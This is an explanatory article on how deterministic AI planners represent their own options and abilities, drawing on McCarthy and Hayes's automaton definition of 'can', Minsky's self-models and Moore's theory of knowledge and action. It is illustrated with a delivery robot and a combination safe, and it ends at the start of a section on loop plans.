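# How machines model their own abilities and choose among options

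## The problem of a determined machine that has to consider options

Many computer programs, including chess programs, route planners and the software in some robots, choose what to do by working out where each of several actions would lead and taking the one with the best result. In an ordinary computer, the program and its inputs already determine which action it will choose, but the program still has to treat the other actions as things it could do, or it would have nothing to compare. Philosophers know this difficulty as the problem of free will and determinism. In artificial intelligence (AI), it is also a design problem, because engineers have to decide what a machine should represent about its own abilities. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s.

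Suppose a delivery robot can reach a depot over a bridge or through a tunnel. Its program looks up the traffic, estimates 12 minutes for the bridge and 15 for the tunnel, and sends the robot over the bridge. The program has no random step, so anyone with the code, the map and the morning's traffic data could have run the same calculation an hour earlier and got the same answer. A trip through the tunnel was therefore never consistent with the robot's design and inputs. The program still had to compute how long that trip would take, because without the 15-minute estimate it would have had no basis for choosing the bridge.

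The program cannot begin by ignoring the route that the robot won't take, because it has to compare the routes to find out which one that is. So it must keep both on its list of things the robot can do. But the code rules out one of them, so that entry looks false.

The blog Computational Complexity (2005) asked its readers whether a chess program has free will. The discussion began with a remark by David McAllester, a professor of AI, quoted in Boylston Chess Club's *Chess, Artificial Intelligence and Free Will?* (2005). McAllester thought it fair to say that such a program "considers options", and he saw no difference between his own state when undecided between two options and that of a chess computer that has not finished its calculation. In both cases, the answer does not yet exist in any form the chooser could consult. The comparison does not settle whether earlier events fix the human's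 answer as firmly as the program's.

### Determinism, free will and two ways of acting

A deterministic machine is one whose state and inputs at one moment fix its next state and output. If a(t) is the state of the machine at time t and s(t) is the signal it receives, then some function A gives the next state,

a(t + 1) = A(a(t), s(t)),

and a second function gives the output from the state. Given a starting state and a list of inputs, the machine has exactly one possible history. Philosophers usually mean something larger by determinism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* describes it, as a first approximation, as the claim that the laws of nature are deterministic rather than probabilistic and that they cover everything. The robot's difficulty does not depend on that claim. Its program would still settle the route in a world where some atoms decay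 at random, so long as the decay does not disturb the computer.

Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if earlier events determine every later one. John McCarthy (2000), one of the founders of AI research, held this view. He described compatibilists such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett as granting a person free will if his own internal decision processes determine his actions, even if those processes are deterministic. Incompatibilists say that free will and determinism exclude each other. Hard determinists are incompatibilists who accept determinism and reject free will. Libertarians, in a sense unrelated to politics, are incompatibilists who conclude that people have free will and that some human choices are therefore not determined. Balaguer notes in *Why there are no good arguments for determinism* that libertarianism would be false even if prior events only influenced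 all our conscious decisions in certain freedom-damaging ways, without determining them.

Both kinds of incompatibilist would deny that the delivery robot has free will, but it would still have to choose a route to the depot. McCarthy wrote that AI depends on a compatibilist view, which seems too strong, since a libertarian could write the same route planner without calling its operation free. Two years later, *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002) offered such readers the phrase "imitation free will".

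The difficulty arises only for machines that use conditional choice, which means working out what would follow from taking each option and then taking the preferred one. An option is an action that the machine represents as available and weighs against others. An engineer could instead give the robot a situation-action rule, which goes straight from features of the situation to an action, such as taking the bridge on weekdays before nine. A robot with that rule does not need a list of things it can do. McCarthy counted only conditional choice as an exercise of free will, in his deliberately simple sense of the term. He added that comparing consequences is often too slow, and that people practise a skill partly to replace the comparison with an automatic response.

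Conditional choice also requires information about the chooser. If the tunnel has a clearance of two and a half metres, the planner needs to store the robot's height, or it will list a route that the robot cannot use. A self-model is a machine's internal representation of its own body, abilities or behaviour, which it can use to answer questions about itself. The robot's self-model may contain only its height, top speed and battery level. A richer one could include facts about how the robot makes decisions, which would make it possible to ask the machine itself about free will.

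### Lovelace, Samuel and Turing on what a program can originate

The earliest writers on the subject looked at the machine from outside and asked whether its actions were its own. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published an English translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. She added long notes of her own under the title *Notes by the Translator*. In Note G, reprinted in the notebook *Ada Lovelace* (2012), she warned against exaggerating the Engine's powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform.

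More than a century later, Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel debated the same idea in the journal *Science*. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, rejected the view that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers did not put in. Samuel, whose checkers program improved with practice, replied that September. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denied that a machine has a will and insisted that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either ones the programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones the machine derives from them by the programmer's rules. Anyone who thinks otherwise, he continued, must believe either in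 magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as the machine.

Samuel's description fits the delivery robot fairly well. The preference for short journeys belongs to the programmer, and "take the bridge" is a subsidiary intention that follows from it once the traffic data come in. A compatibilist would reject Samuel's last step, from "mechanical" to "illusion". But the original difficulty remains even if everything Samuel said is true, because the programmer gave the machine a procedure for comparing two routes. The machine has to consider both, and knowing where the procedure came from doesn't help explain how the machine should understand the route it won't take.

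Nine years before Samuel's reply, Alan Turing discussed both Lovelace's remark and free will in *Can digital computers think?* (1951), a radio talk for the BBC's Third Programme. He accepted that, barring a mechanical fault, a machine does only what its programmers order it to do, but he denied that they must therefore know what they are ordering. He compared this to planting a seed without understanding germination. If a program led to something interesting that nobody had anticipated, Turing was inclined to say that the machine had originated it.

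*Can Digital Computers Think?* notes that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, while a programmed computer's behaviour is completely determined. Turing saw two ways to reconcile these facts. The feeling of free will may be an illusion, or people may really have free will but show no sign of it in their behaviour. In that case, even a machine that imitated a person perfectly would be a sham. Turing did not know how anyone could decide between these possibilities, but under either one the machine would need to appear to have free will. The designer could achieve this by connecting it to a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. Turing thought even that was unnecessary, since it is easy to build a deterministic machine whose behaviour appears random to anyone who does not know its construction.

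Turing said that a random element would not solve his main problem, how to program a machine to think. It would not solve the delivery robot's problem either. With a roulette wheel on board, the robot would sometimes go through the tunnel, and its owner could no longer predict its route, but the program would have no more information about which routes the robot can take or what each would require. Turing's remarks on surprise are limited in a similar way, because they concern what an observer fails to foresee. The owner may foresee that the robot will take the bridge before the program has worked that out.

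### Minsky's account of why a machine would believe itself free

In *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965), Marvin Minsky, who worked on AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to explain why people give confused answers to questions about mind and body. He thought the explanation would also apply to any machine intelligent enough to be asked such questions.

Minsky began by defining an object A\* as a model of an object A, for an observer B, to the extent that B can use A\* to answer questions about A that interest B. The definition includes an observer because whether one thing is a model of another depends on the questions somebody wants to answer. A man, M, who can answer questions about the world without trying everything out must have some model of the world inside him, which Minsky called W\*. Since the man is part of the world, W\* contains a model of him, M\*. He can use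 M\* to answer a question about how tall he is. To say what kind of thing he is, he needs general statements about M\*, and these have to come from a further model, M\*\*, which describes his model of himself.

So when people answer a broad question about their own nature, they describe the form of their self-model. Minsky thought that people's models of themselves fall roughly into two parts, one for the body as a physical object and one for goals, meanings and social life. A man who consults M\*\* finds these two loosely connected parts and says that he has a mind as well as a body. Minsky thought this explained why people believe in dualism, and the explanation works whether or not dualism is true.

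Minsky treated free will similarly, with one more step. When a person considers how his mind works, the model M\*\* shows some areas where he recognises rules and others where he recognises none. He could attribute the unexplained areas to chance, but chance would control him as much as rules would, and he dislikes both. Minsky conjectured that this dislike begins in childhood, when people learn to recognise and resist compulsion, and that they later extend the resistance, illogically, to laws of nature. The person therefore adds a third region to the model and calls it the will. It stays empty because he moves any regularity he notices there to the part that runs by rules, which leaves nothing definite to say about the will.

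At least part of Minsky's account carries over to machines such as the delivery robot. Suppose the robot's self-model records the two routes, the two estimates and the final choice, but nothing about the code that turned the estimates into a choice. A description of the robot based only on this model would include two open routes and a decision, but not what led from one to the other. This gap arises simply because the self-model is incomplete. According to Minsky, people fill the gap with a will. The emotional half of his account gives no reason to expect a robot to do the same, because it had no childhood and doesn't resent compulsion. He also offered no experiments to support that half of the account for people.

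Minsky pointed out that it is logically possible for a machine to hold a complete description of itself and use it to calculate what it would do in a hypothetical situation. The machine cannot analyse every step of its own operation as it happens, because it would never get past the first step, but with enough memory it could later examine a recorded state in full detail. Minsky still expected practical self-models to be partial. He also expected advanced problem solvers to have self-models, because planning requires a machine to represent its own goals and resources.

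He concluded that intelligent machines would probably turn out as confused and stubborn about free will as people are. He added that the strength of a machine's conviction is evidence only of how the machine models itself. A robot's claim that it is or isn't free would therefore not be evidence that the claim is true.

### The requirement of 1969

In Minsky's account, the idea of free will has no function, because the part of the model with that name holds no information. The robot's list of routes does hold definite information, and the planner fails without it. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, started from that practical need. They wanted a program that decides what to do by proof. It would store its knowledge as sentences in a logical language, search for a strategy that it could prove would reach its goal, and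 then carry out that strategy. They also described a simpler version, the Missouri program (motto: "Show me"), which relies on a human experimenter to supply the proof, checks each step, and acts once the proof establishes that it should.

In "Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence" (1969), McCarthy and Hayes argued that anyone who tries to build an intelligent program has to take sides on some old philosophical questions, and they listed eight commitments. The seventh concerns free will, which they said now "assumes an acute but concrete form". People often decide what to do by evaluating the results of the different actions they can take. An intelligent program must do the same, using an exact formal sense of "can", and it must be able to show that it has these alternatives "without denying that it is ...".

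The wording rules out several easy answers. A designer can't make both routes count as open by giving the robot the belief that nothing yet determines its next move, because that belief would be false, and McCarthy and Hayes meant to judge their program by how well its beliefs agreed with what people observe and know. Defining "can" as "consistent with all the facts", including the robot's own program, also fails, because the bridge would then be the only thing the robot can do, leaving it no alternatives to compare. A situation-action rule would avoid both problems, but only by dropping the evaluation of alternatives, which they thought an intelligent program must use. They did not look to physics for an answer either. In a footnote, they concede that their assumption of determinism is hard to reconcile with quantum mechanics, but reply that modern physics is irrelevant both to common-sense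 decisions and to the free will problem.

The demand is philosophically modest. It requires a true sentence of the form "I can take the tunnel" that the robot could hold together with the true sentence "I will take the bridge", and it leaves open whether the robot deserves praise or blame for its route. McCarthy's later statements go further. *What has AI in Common with Philosophy?* (1996) asked designers to build robots that can regard themselves as having choices to make, and described this as having free will. *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy* (2006) held that a robot that reasons by logic must regard itself as having a kind of free will, and "indeed has" it, though it is a deterministic device. The claim that the robot actually has free will needs a further argument, because the robot might need to suppose this in order to plan even if it were false.

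McCarthy and Hayes answered that worry, as far as abilities go, by proposing to treat "can" as a matter of fact about the machine and its surroundings. To define what a machine can do, they imagine its output lines disconnected and ask what signals sent along those lines from outside could bring about.

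## What a machine can do, defined by cutting its outputs

McCarthy and Hayes described the world as a system of automata, simple deterministic machines that change state at each tick of a clock and send one another signals along fixed lines. One automaton might stand for a person in a room, and one or more others for the room. If no signals enter from outside the system, the starting states determine everything that happens afterwards.

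Let S be a system of this kind and p one of its automata. To find out what p can do, McCarthy and Hayes disconnect every output line of p and replace it with a free line, which carries signals from outside. Call the altered system Sᵖ. The automaton p is still there, and it receives signals and changes state as before, but its own outputs no longer reach anything. They then write

can(p, π, s)

for the statement that p can bring about the condition π in the situation s. The statement is true if some sequence of signals on the free lines, starting from s, eventually puts the system into a state that satisfies π.

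Let p be the delivery robot's route planner, and let π be the condition that the robot has reached the depot through the tunnel. Some sequence of steering commands would bring about π, so the robot can take the tunnel. But it will take the bridge, because the planner sends the commands for the bridge when its outputs are connected. "I can take the tunnel" is about Sᵖ, and "I will take the bridge" is about S. The robot can believe both without contradiction and without denying that it is a deterministic machine, as McCarthy and Hayes required.

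This is a generous notion of ability. It has no time limit, so any deadline has to be part of π. It also requires only that a successful sequence exist, however hard it would be to find.

McCarthy and Hayes did not expect a robot to store its knowledge of the world as automata. An automaton that represented what one person knows might need 2 to the power of 10¹⁰ states. Since a person can pick up any object in a room, he would also need a signal line to every object. Their most serious objection was that nobody knows a person well enough to list his internal states. They called a representation metaphysically adequate if the world could have that form without contradicting the facts of interest, and epistemologically adequate if someone can use it in practice to express the facts he has. Automata are adequate only in the metaphysical sense. They can define "can", but a robot needs another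 language to reason about what it can do.

### An example with three automata

McCarthy and Hayes illustrated the definition with a system small enough to work through by hand. They wrote its rules as arithmetic. McCarthy recommended this notation in *Notes on Automata and Artificial Intelligence* (1975) because tables of states soon become impractical. Even the smallest calculators have more than a million states.

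Automaton 1 sends the signal s1 to automaton 2, automaton 2 sends s2 back to automaton 1, and automaton 3 sends s3 to automaton 2. Their states are a1, a2 and a3. Each rule uses the present values of the states and signals:

| Automaton | Signal it sends now | State at the next tick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s1 is 2 if a1 is 0, and 1 otherwise | a1 + s2 |
| 2 | s2 is always 1 | a2 + s1 + twice s3 |
| 3 | s3 is 0 if a3 is 0, and 1 otherwise | 0 if a3 is 0, and a3 + 1 otherwise |

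All states and signals are natural numbers, including zero, as McCarthy (2000) specified when he revised the example. Every automaton starts in state 0, and the system runs as follows.

| Time | a1 | a2 | a3 | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Automaton 2 goes straight from 0 to 2. Nothing in its rule subtracts, so it can never go back down to state 1.

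Suppose we cut the line that carries s1 and send signals along it from outside. If the signal at time 0 is 1 instead of 2, then a2(1) = 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, so automaton 1 can put automaton 2 in state 1. Automaton 1 doesn't do this in the intact system because its rule makes it send 2 while it is in state 0. McCarthy summed up this result as "can … but won't", based on a remark his daughter made when she was four.

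For automaton 3, we restore s1 and cut the line that carries s3. Automaton 1 again sends 2 at time 0, so a2(1) = 2 + 2s3(0), which is at least 2 whatever s3(0) is. After that, automaton 2's state cannot fall, so automaton 3 cannot put it in state 1. This result depends on the signals being natural numbers. If the free line could carry −1 at time 0 and 0 at time 1, automaton 2 would stay at 0 for one step and then move to 1.

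Automaton 2 can't put itself in state 1 either. Its only output goes to automaton 1, and by the time a change there could have any effect, automaton 2 is already in state 2.

These are not strictly finite automata, because two of the states grow forever. Capping every state at some large number would make them finite and leave the results unchanged. Counters that returned to zero after reaching a maximum would not work, because automaton 2 would then pass through state 1 on its second cycle.

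### When signals come in from outside

The example is a closed system. For systems that also receive signals from outside, McCarthy and Hayes offered two versions of "can". Under can_a, p can achieve a goal if one fixed sequence of outputs from p would achieve it whatever the outside signals are. Under can_b, the outputs may depend on what p receives, so p can achieve the goal if some automaton in its place would achieve it for every possible series of outside signals.

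Suppose the city closes either the bridge or the tunnel each morning, and a light at the junction shows which is open. No fixed list of steering commands gets the robot to the depot every morning, so it cannot get there in the sense of can_a. It can in the sense of can_b, because a planner that read the light and turned accordingly would always succeed, even if the robot's actual planner does not read the light. But if no signal from the light reaches the planner, and the robot has no other way to find out which route is open, then it cannot get there in the sense of can_b either.

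Whatever p can do in the sense of can_a, it can also do in the sense of can_b, since a replacement automaton can ignore its inputs. In a closed system the two senses coincide, because everything else in the system responds to the replacement in a fixed way. The replacement therefore sends one particular sequence, and that sequence would have worked by itself.

McCarthy and Hayes did not know which version was preferable, and McCarthy later thought both would probably be useful. For a robot, the choice depends on whether it can observe anything after it commits itself. A planner that assumed can_a would often reject errands that a robot with a camera could complete, while one that assumed can_b would overestimate what a robot could do without observing anything.

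### Where to make the cut

It isn't obvious which lines count as a person's outputs. McCarthy and Hayes imagined a person as several automata, one inside another, and showed that his abilities depend on which lines are cut.

If the cut comes at the joints, any sequence of joint movements is available. This is the right cut for asking whether a man can fit through a given hole. But it also implies that he can run at top speed for an hour and jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would achieve each.

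If we instead make the cut further in, where nerve impulses leave the spinal cord for the muscles, the muscles are part of the intact system, so their limits count. The man can no longer jump over the building, but he can ride a unicycle, even if he has never tried, because suitable nerve signals would keep him upright.

McCarthy and Hayes thought that a cut further in would match ordinary speech in the most cases. They supposed an "organ of will" that makes decisions and passes them to the main part of the brain, which holds all the person's knowledge of particular facts and tries to carry the decisions out. If the cut is made between the two, a man who does not know the President's secret telephone number cannot dial it. But if somebody asks whether he can dial that particular number, giving the digits, the answer is yes.

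The cut alone probably does not produce this result. In their definition, π is a condition on the state of the world, and the President's telephone rings no matter who worked out the digits. If the organ of will can order the man to press one key after another, then some sequence of orders makes the telephone ring, so by the definition he can dial the number. To avoid this, McCarthy and Hayes would have to restrict what the will can order or make knowledge a separate condition of ability.

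In 2000, McCarthy accepted that nobody can define the organ of will precisely and presumed that it corresponds to no specific part of the brain, but he defended the concept as a useful approximation.

In a closed system, moving the cut inwards never adds to the person's abilities and may reduce them. Any sequence of decisions produces some sequence of nerve signals, which in turn produces some sequence of joint movements, so joint movements can produce any result that decisions can. With outside inputs, this still holds for can_b but can fail for can_a. For example, a single decision to walk to the door may succeed on any floor because reflexes adjust the steps, but no fixed list of joint movements would work on every floor.

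Even the organ of will doesn't account for every use of "can". McCarthy and Hayes mention the sentence "I cannot go without saying goodbye, because this would hurt the child's feelings". The obstacle here is the speaker's concern for the child, which helps form the decision, so counting it as a limit would require a cut inside the will. Continuing this way might lead to a superfluous notion of "can", on which a person can do only what he actually does.

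They concluded that nobody should look for a single best notion of "can", since people use several, sometimes in one sentence. In *Free will and determinism*, a 1984 letter to Don Perlis, McCarthy still held that replacing a robot's outputs with external inputs describes what it can do. But he wrote that their earlier paper had invited carping by not making clear how many different automaton systems the various uses of "can" require.

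The delivery robot also needs more than one cut. If the cut is at the wheels, the robot can turn sharply at full speed, because some sequence of wheel movements does that. If the cut is between the planner and the motor controller, what the robot can do also depends on the battery and the controller's safety limits. The planner should normally use this inner cut, because it can choose only its own commands. An engineer considering replacing the motor controller would want to know what the robot could do with a cut further out.

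### Matches, mistakes and near misses

McCarthy and Hayes used the same operation to explain some counterfactuals, sentences about what would have happened if something had been different. Their example was "If I had struck this match yesterday at this time it would have lit". To evaluate it, we imagine the world as it was at that time yesterday, but with the nerves that lead from the speaker's head cut and the signals for striking a match sent along them. Whether the match lights then has a definite answer, which depends on such things as whether it was wet.

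They thought a program would need sentences of this kind to learn from its mistakes. If the robot loses an hour behind an accident on the bridge, it can take the situation in which it set out, substitute the commands for the tunnel, and work out when it would have arrived. If the tunnel would have been faster, and the traffic data gave some warning, the robot has a reason to change how it estimates journey times. The comparison requires a cut, because the same program with the same data would have taken the bridge again. In his letter to Perlis, McCarthy kept this use but considered it more important for a robot to list what it can achieve now than to reason about what it could have done.

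By a similar definition, p caused the condition π if changing p's output would have prevented π. This test works for automaton 1, which caused automaton 2 to be in state 2 at time 1. It fails when there is a second sufficient cause. In his review of a later article by Costello and McCarthy, *Useful Counterfactuals*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the example of a firing squad in which the prisoner would still have died if the first rifleman had not shot. If the same is true of every other rifleman, the test implies that none of them caused the death.

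Costello and McCarthy (1999) extended the account to experiences that a reasoner nearly had. In their example, a driver overtakes near the top of a hill and learns that he would have crashed head-on if a car had come over the top at that moment. This counterfactual changes the signal from the traffic and keeps the driver's own action the same. They called a counterfactual useful if believing it can affect behaviour, and a driver who believes this one will overtake more cautiously. From a single uneventful drive, he also learns the ordinary fact that overtaking under those conditions is unsafe.

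### Ability as a matter of position

With either version of "can", p's abilities depend on its place in the system and would stay the same if another automaton took that place. McCarthy and Hayes admitted that this is "somewhat counter-intuitive". For example, a beginner at chess in a winning position can do everything a grandmaster could do there, because the same moves are available to both when the line that carries moves from the player to the board is cut.

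Their answer was to divide the person more finely. Strength seems to belong to a man's character, but if we cut at the nerves, his muscles lie outside the part whose abilities are in question and limit him as a wall would. If we cut far enough in, skill and memory also become limits. By choosing where to cut, we can treat nearly any trait as part of the person's circumstances, except those that work by shaping the decision itself, such as the concern for the child.

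That exception is useful for planning. The delivery robot prefers short journeys, and this preference will rule out the tunnel. If the planner treated the preference as a limit on what it can do, it would have to exclude the tunnel before comparing the routes. The exception is more troubling when people ask whether someone who acted from terror or addiction could have done otherwise, a question philosophers have long debated. In the 1984 letter, McCarthy attributed their interest in "could have" to a concern with praise and blame, and said that one can study "can" without considering either.

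By 2000 McCarthy was explicitly concluding that an agent's environment, rather than its internal structure, determines what it can do. He wrote Poss(P, s) for the set of results that agent P can achieve in situation s, and used this set to measure the external side of free will. East Germany, he wrote, did not deprive its citizens of any freedom that might come from quantum mechanics or chaos, but it did deny them choices. A citizen at the border had the same kind of brain as people in the West but could achieve fewer results.

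Position alone doesn't determine what a machine can do, because the answer also depends on which signals we allow on the free lines. For example, if the free line may carry any natural number, automaton 1 can send 0 at the start and so be in state 1 while automaton 2 is still in state 0. But automaton 1 has no state in which it sends 0. If the line may carry only 1 and 2, the signals that automaton 1 has states for sending, it can't bring about this condition. Similarly, if a robot has no reverse gear, it makes sense to leave "reverse" off its list of signals, so that the list describes how the robot is built.

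### The two Martians

Another difficulty is that the definition requires the world to be divided into automata first, and different divisions give different abilities. McCarthy and Hayes imagined two Martians watching people in a room. One describes the room as a collection of interacting people, while the other groups all the heads into one automaton and all the bodies into another. In the second description, cutting the head automaton's outputs frees the outputs of every head at once, so that automaton can make everyone in the room stand up together. Individuals have no abilities in this description because it doesn't represent them separately.

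The Martian who sees people can reply that dividing the room into people gives a fuller analysis, because a head interacts more closely with its own body than with other heads. He can add that when the meeting ends, the heads will stop interacting with one another but keep interacting with their bodies.

McCarthy and Hayes turned this reply into a counting argument. The argument represents the world as an automaton A with k states and no inputs. Each state of A goes in its own cell of a grid with m rows, n columns and at least k cells. (The paper required m and n each to be at least k, which McCarthy corrected in 2000.) Every such grid splits A into two automata, B, whose states are the rows, and C, whose states are the columns. In general, the next row and the next column each depend on both the present row and the present column, so B and C have to signal their states to each other. But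 if several columns have the same effect on B, C can send one signal for all of them. The division is better when B and C need fewer different signals relative to their numbers of states.

They proposed to count the automata with k states and compare that number with the number of two-part systems that use few signals. They thought the calculation was "not worth working out in detail", but said it shows that only a few automata have a good division.

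A small case supports them, with 100 states on a ten-by-ten grid and two possible signals in each direction. Each half has 10²⁰ possible rules for its next state and 2¹⁰ for its output, which makes about 10⁴⁶ two-part systems. There are 100! ways to fill the grid, about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷, but this counts each division (10!)² times, because reordering the rows and columns doesn't change it. So at most about 7 × 10¹⁹⁰ of the 10²⁰⁰ possible transition rules for 100 states can have such a division, which is fewer than one in a billion.

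McCarthy and Hayes inferred from this rarity that an automaton with one good division is very unlikely to have another, apart from a renaming of its states. They concluded that it is "overwhelmingly probable" that the usual division of the world into people and things has a unique and objective status, and that "can" shares this status.

This inference fails because rare properties often occur together. Few people own a yacht, but yacht owners are not especially unlikely to own a second boat. A world made of three loosely connected things has three good divisions into two parts, depending on which thing stands alone. McCarthy and Hayes could reply that all three come from a single finer division, but that reply doesn't cover two identical pendulums joined by a weak spring. We can describe this system as two pendulums that interact slightly. For small swings, we can also describe it as two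 patterns of motion, swinging together and swinging in opposition, which do not interact at all. The patterns are the better division by the standard of fewest signals, and no regrouping of the pendulums produces them. McCarthy and Hayes came close to this example when they mentioned a creature that would treat the wave components of matter as the separate automata. Their count gives every possible transition rule equal weight, but the laws of physics are highly structured.

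The Martian who sees people can still win his argument, because he only has to show that his division is better than the division into heads and bodies. But he can't claim that no other division would work as well.

McCarthy repeated the counting argument in 2000, though he told readers willing to take the division for granted that they could skip it. He had already been more cautious in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). The definition requires that one component of the world can change while the rest stay the same, and McCarthy wrote in the 1979 paper that this structure usually exists only in approximate models of the world. Suppose that in some model a quantity u depends on x, y and z, with u = 3 when all three are 1, and u = 5 when x is 2 and the others are 1. In the model, u would be 5 if x were 2, but someone may object that in the world y would then have been different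 too. McCarthy added that the 1969 paper did not mention that sentences with "can" do not necessarily translate into single assertions about the world.

McCarthy still thought such sentences could be definitely true or false. In his example, two ski instructors disagree about a pupil's fall. One says the pupil would have stayed up if he had bent his knees, and the other blames him for not putting his weight on the downhill ski. They watch a film of the fall and agree that the first instructor was right. McCarthy argued that they can settle the matter because they share a theory of skiing in which knees and weight can vary separately, and that other evidence supports the theory.

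This moves the problem to the choice of theory. In his review, Pearl asked where the separate components are in any given story, and he took them to be the mechanisms that determine each variable. Costello and McCarthy conceded that their theorem did not address where the components come from. The designer of a delivery robot can manage without a general answer, because she decided where the planner ends and the motor controller begins, and she can write that boundary into the robot's self-model. But nobody has drawn such a boundary for the robot when it has to judge what the people around it can do.

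## Ability that depends on what the machine knows

Suppose the depot keeps its parcels in a safe with the combination 34125, and the delivery robot has an arm that can turn the dial. Some sequence of arm movements opens the safe, so the robot can open it under the definition that cuts the robot's output lines, and so can any other machine with the same arm. But a robot that doesn't know the combination can't open the safe at will. If its planner treated "open the safe" as an option, the robot would accept errands it couldn't finish.

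The problem remains even if the robot's outputs can depend on what it observes, as in can_b, because the combination is part of the starting situation rather than a signal from outside. In that situation, the movements for 34125 always work.

McCarthy and Hayes discussed a safe like this one later in the same paper, using a logical language now called the situation calculus. A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant, and result(p, σ, s) is the situation that results when person p carries out action or strategy σ, starting in situation s. The rule for a safe with a key is easy to write in this language. If p is at the safe and has a key that fits, then the safe is open in the situation that results from p's using the key. McCarthy and Hayes found no parallel rule for a combination, because it isn't clear what it would mean for somebody to "have" the number 34125.

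Instead, they introduced a function that gives p's idea of the safe's combination. They assumed that p knows what his own idea is, so dialling it is always a feasible strategy for him, and it opens the safe if his idea is right. They did the same for telephone numbers, but disliked needing a new function each time. A single function for "p's idea of x" would have conflicted with their logic, which lets a program replace any expression with an equal one. If John's number is 3217580, the program could infer that p knows John's number from the trivial fact that p understands the number 3217580.

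### Knowing which action to take

Robert Moore, a researcher at SRI International in California, developed a more general account. He presented it in *A Formal Theory of Knowledge and Action* (Moore, 1985) as part of a three-year project. *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (Moore, Croft and colleagues, 1985) reported on that project. His main thesis was that the knowledge an action requires is knowing which action to take. A robot can know that dialling the combination would open the safe and still not know what to do, because it doesn't know which movements count as dialling the combination. Moore thought the same was true of everyday commands. A robot told to put somebody's favourite block back in its original position doesn't know what to do if it doesn't know which block or which position is meant.

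Moore described what a machine knows in terms of possible worlds, the states of affairs compatible with its knowledge. The machine knows a statement if the statement is true in all of them. If a robot doesn't know the combination, the combination is 34125 in one possible world and 34111 in another. "Dial the combination" therefore describes different actions in different worlds, while "dial 34125" describes the same action in every world. The robot knows which action to take when it can identify the action by a description that refers to the same action in every world and that the robot could carry out directly.

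Moore wrote Can(A, ACT, P) for the statement that agent A knows how to achieve P by doing ACT. In the simplest case, this holds if

∃x Know(A, x = ACT ∧ Res(Do(A, ACT), P)).

In words, there is a particular action x such that A knows that x is the action ACT, and knows that P would be true as a result of doing it. This would be too strict as a general definition, because it requires A to know every step before starting. Moore therefore added a second condition, which is also sufficient:

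∃x Know(A, Do(A, (x; REST)) = Do(A, ACT) ∧ Res(Do(A, x), Can(A, REST, P))).

By Moore's definition, an agent A can achieve P by doing ACT only if it meets one of a set of conditions. One of them is that there is a first step x such that A knows that doing x followed by REST amounts to doing ACT, and that after x it will be able to achieve P by doing REST.

Suppose the combination is written on a paper in the drawer, and the robot knows this. It plans to open the drawer, read the paper and dial the combination. The robot fails the first condition because it doesn't yet know which movements the last step involves. But it knows how to open the drawer, so it meets the second condition if it knows that it will then be able to finish the plan. It also knows how to read the paper. After reading it, the robot will know which number is the combination, so dialling will meet the first condition. The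 robot can work all this out before it knows the number.

If the paper is in the drawer but the robot doesn't know that, it doesn't know how to open the safe, even though everything it needs is within reach. It might still open the drawer while looking for something else, find the paper and open the safe. Moore's definition excludes this case because it covers only what the robot could set out to do.

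The theory also handles conditional plans, such as "if the bridge is open, take it, and otherwise take the tunnel". Moore and colleagues explain that an earlier version needed a separate rule that the agent must know whether the condition is true. The new version doesn't need that rule, because the plan describes one action if the bridge is open and another if it is closed. A robot that doesn't know whether the bridge is open therefore doesn't know which action the plan describes.

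### One plan for every possibility

A robot that has never seen the combination still knows that the safe has one, and therefore knows that some number opens it. What it lacks is knowledge of some particular number that it opens the safe. The two statements differ only in the order of "know" and "there is":

Know(A, ∃x (dialling x opens the safe))

∃x Know(A, dialling x opens the safe)

The first is true if every possible world contains a number that works, even if it's a different number in each. The second requires the same number to work in all of them.

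A robot that doesn't know the combination may still have a plan that works in every possible world. If the combination has five digits, the robot can try 00000, 00001 and so on, and it will open the safe after at most 100,000 attempts. Moore's definition allows this plan because it sets no time limit. To say that the robot doesn't know how to open the safe, we need to add a deadline or suppose that the safe locks permanently after three wrong attempts.

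The same issue arises in logics of strategic ability, which describe what an agent or a group can guarantee whatever everyone else does. In alternating-time temporal logic, a widely used example, a group can guarantee a result if its members have strategies that together always produce it. A strategy assigns an action to each state of the system, or to each history of states. Without further restrictions on strategies, the ignorant robot counts as able to guarantee that the safe opens on the first try. Its strategy is to dial 34125 in states where the combination is 34125, 34111 in states where it is 34111, and so on. The robot can't follow this strategy without knowing the combination.

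Logicians therefore restrict agents with incomplete information to uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action in any two states the agent can't tell apart. This excludes the strategy that matches the dial to the hidden number, but having a uniform strategy that works isn't enough for the robot to know how to open the safe. "Always dial 34125" is uniform and happens to open this safe. To know how, the robot needs one uniform strategy that succeeds from every state it considers possible. Later logics of knowing how express this requirement with a single operator, which says that an agent knows how to achieve a goal when one plan works in all the states compatible with its knowledge.

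### Plans with no fixed number of steps

Many plans contain a loop that ends when the agent observes something. McCarthy and Hayes gave the example of walking until you come to Chestnut Street. The agent must look at the street sign on each pass through the loop, and it may not know how many blocks it will have to walk.

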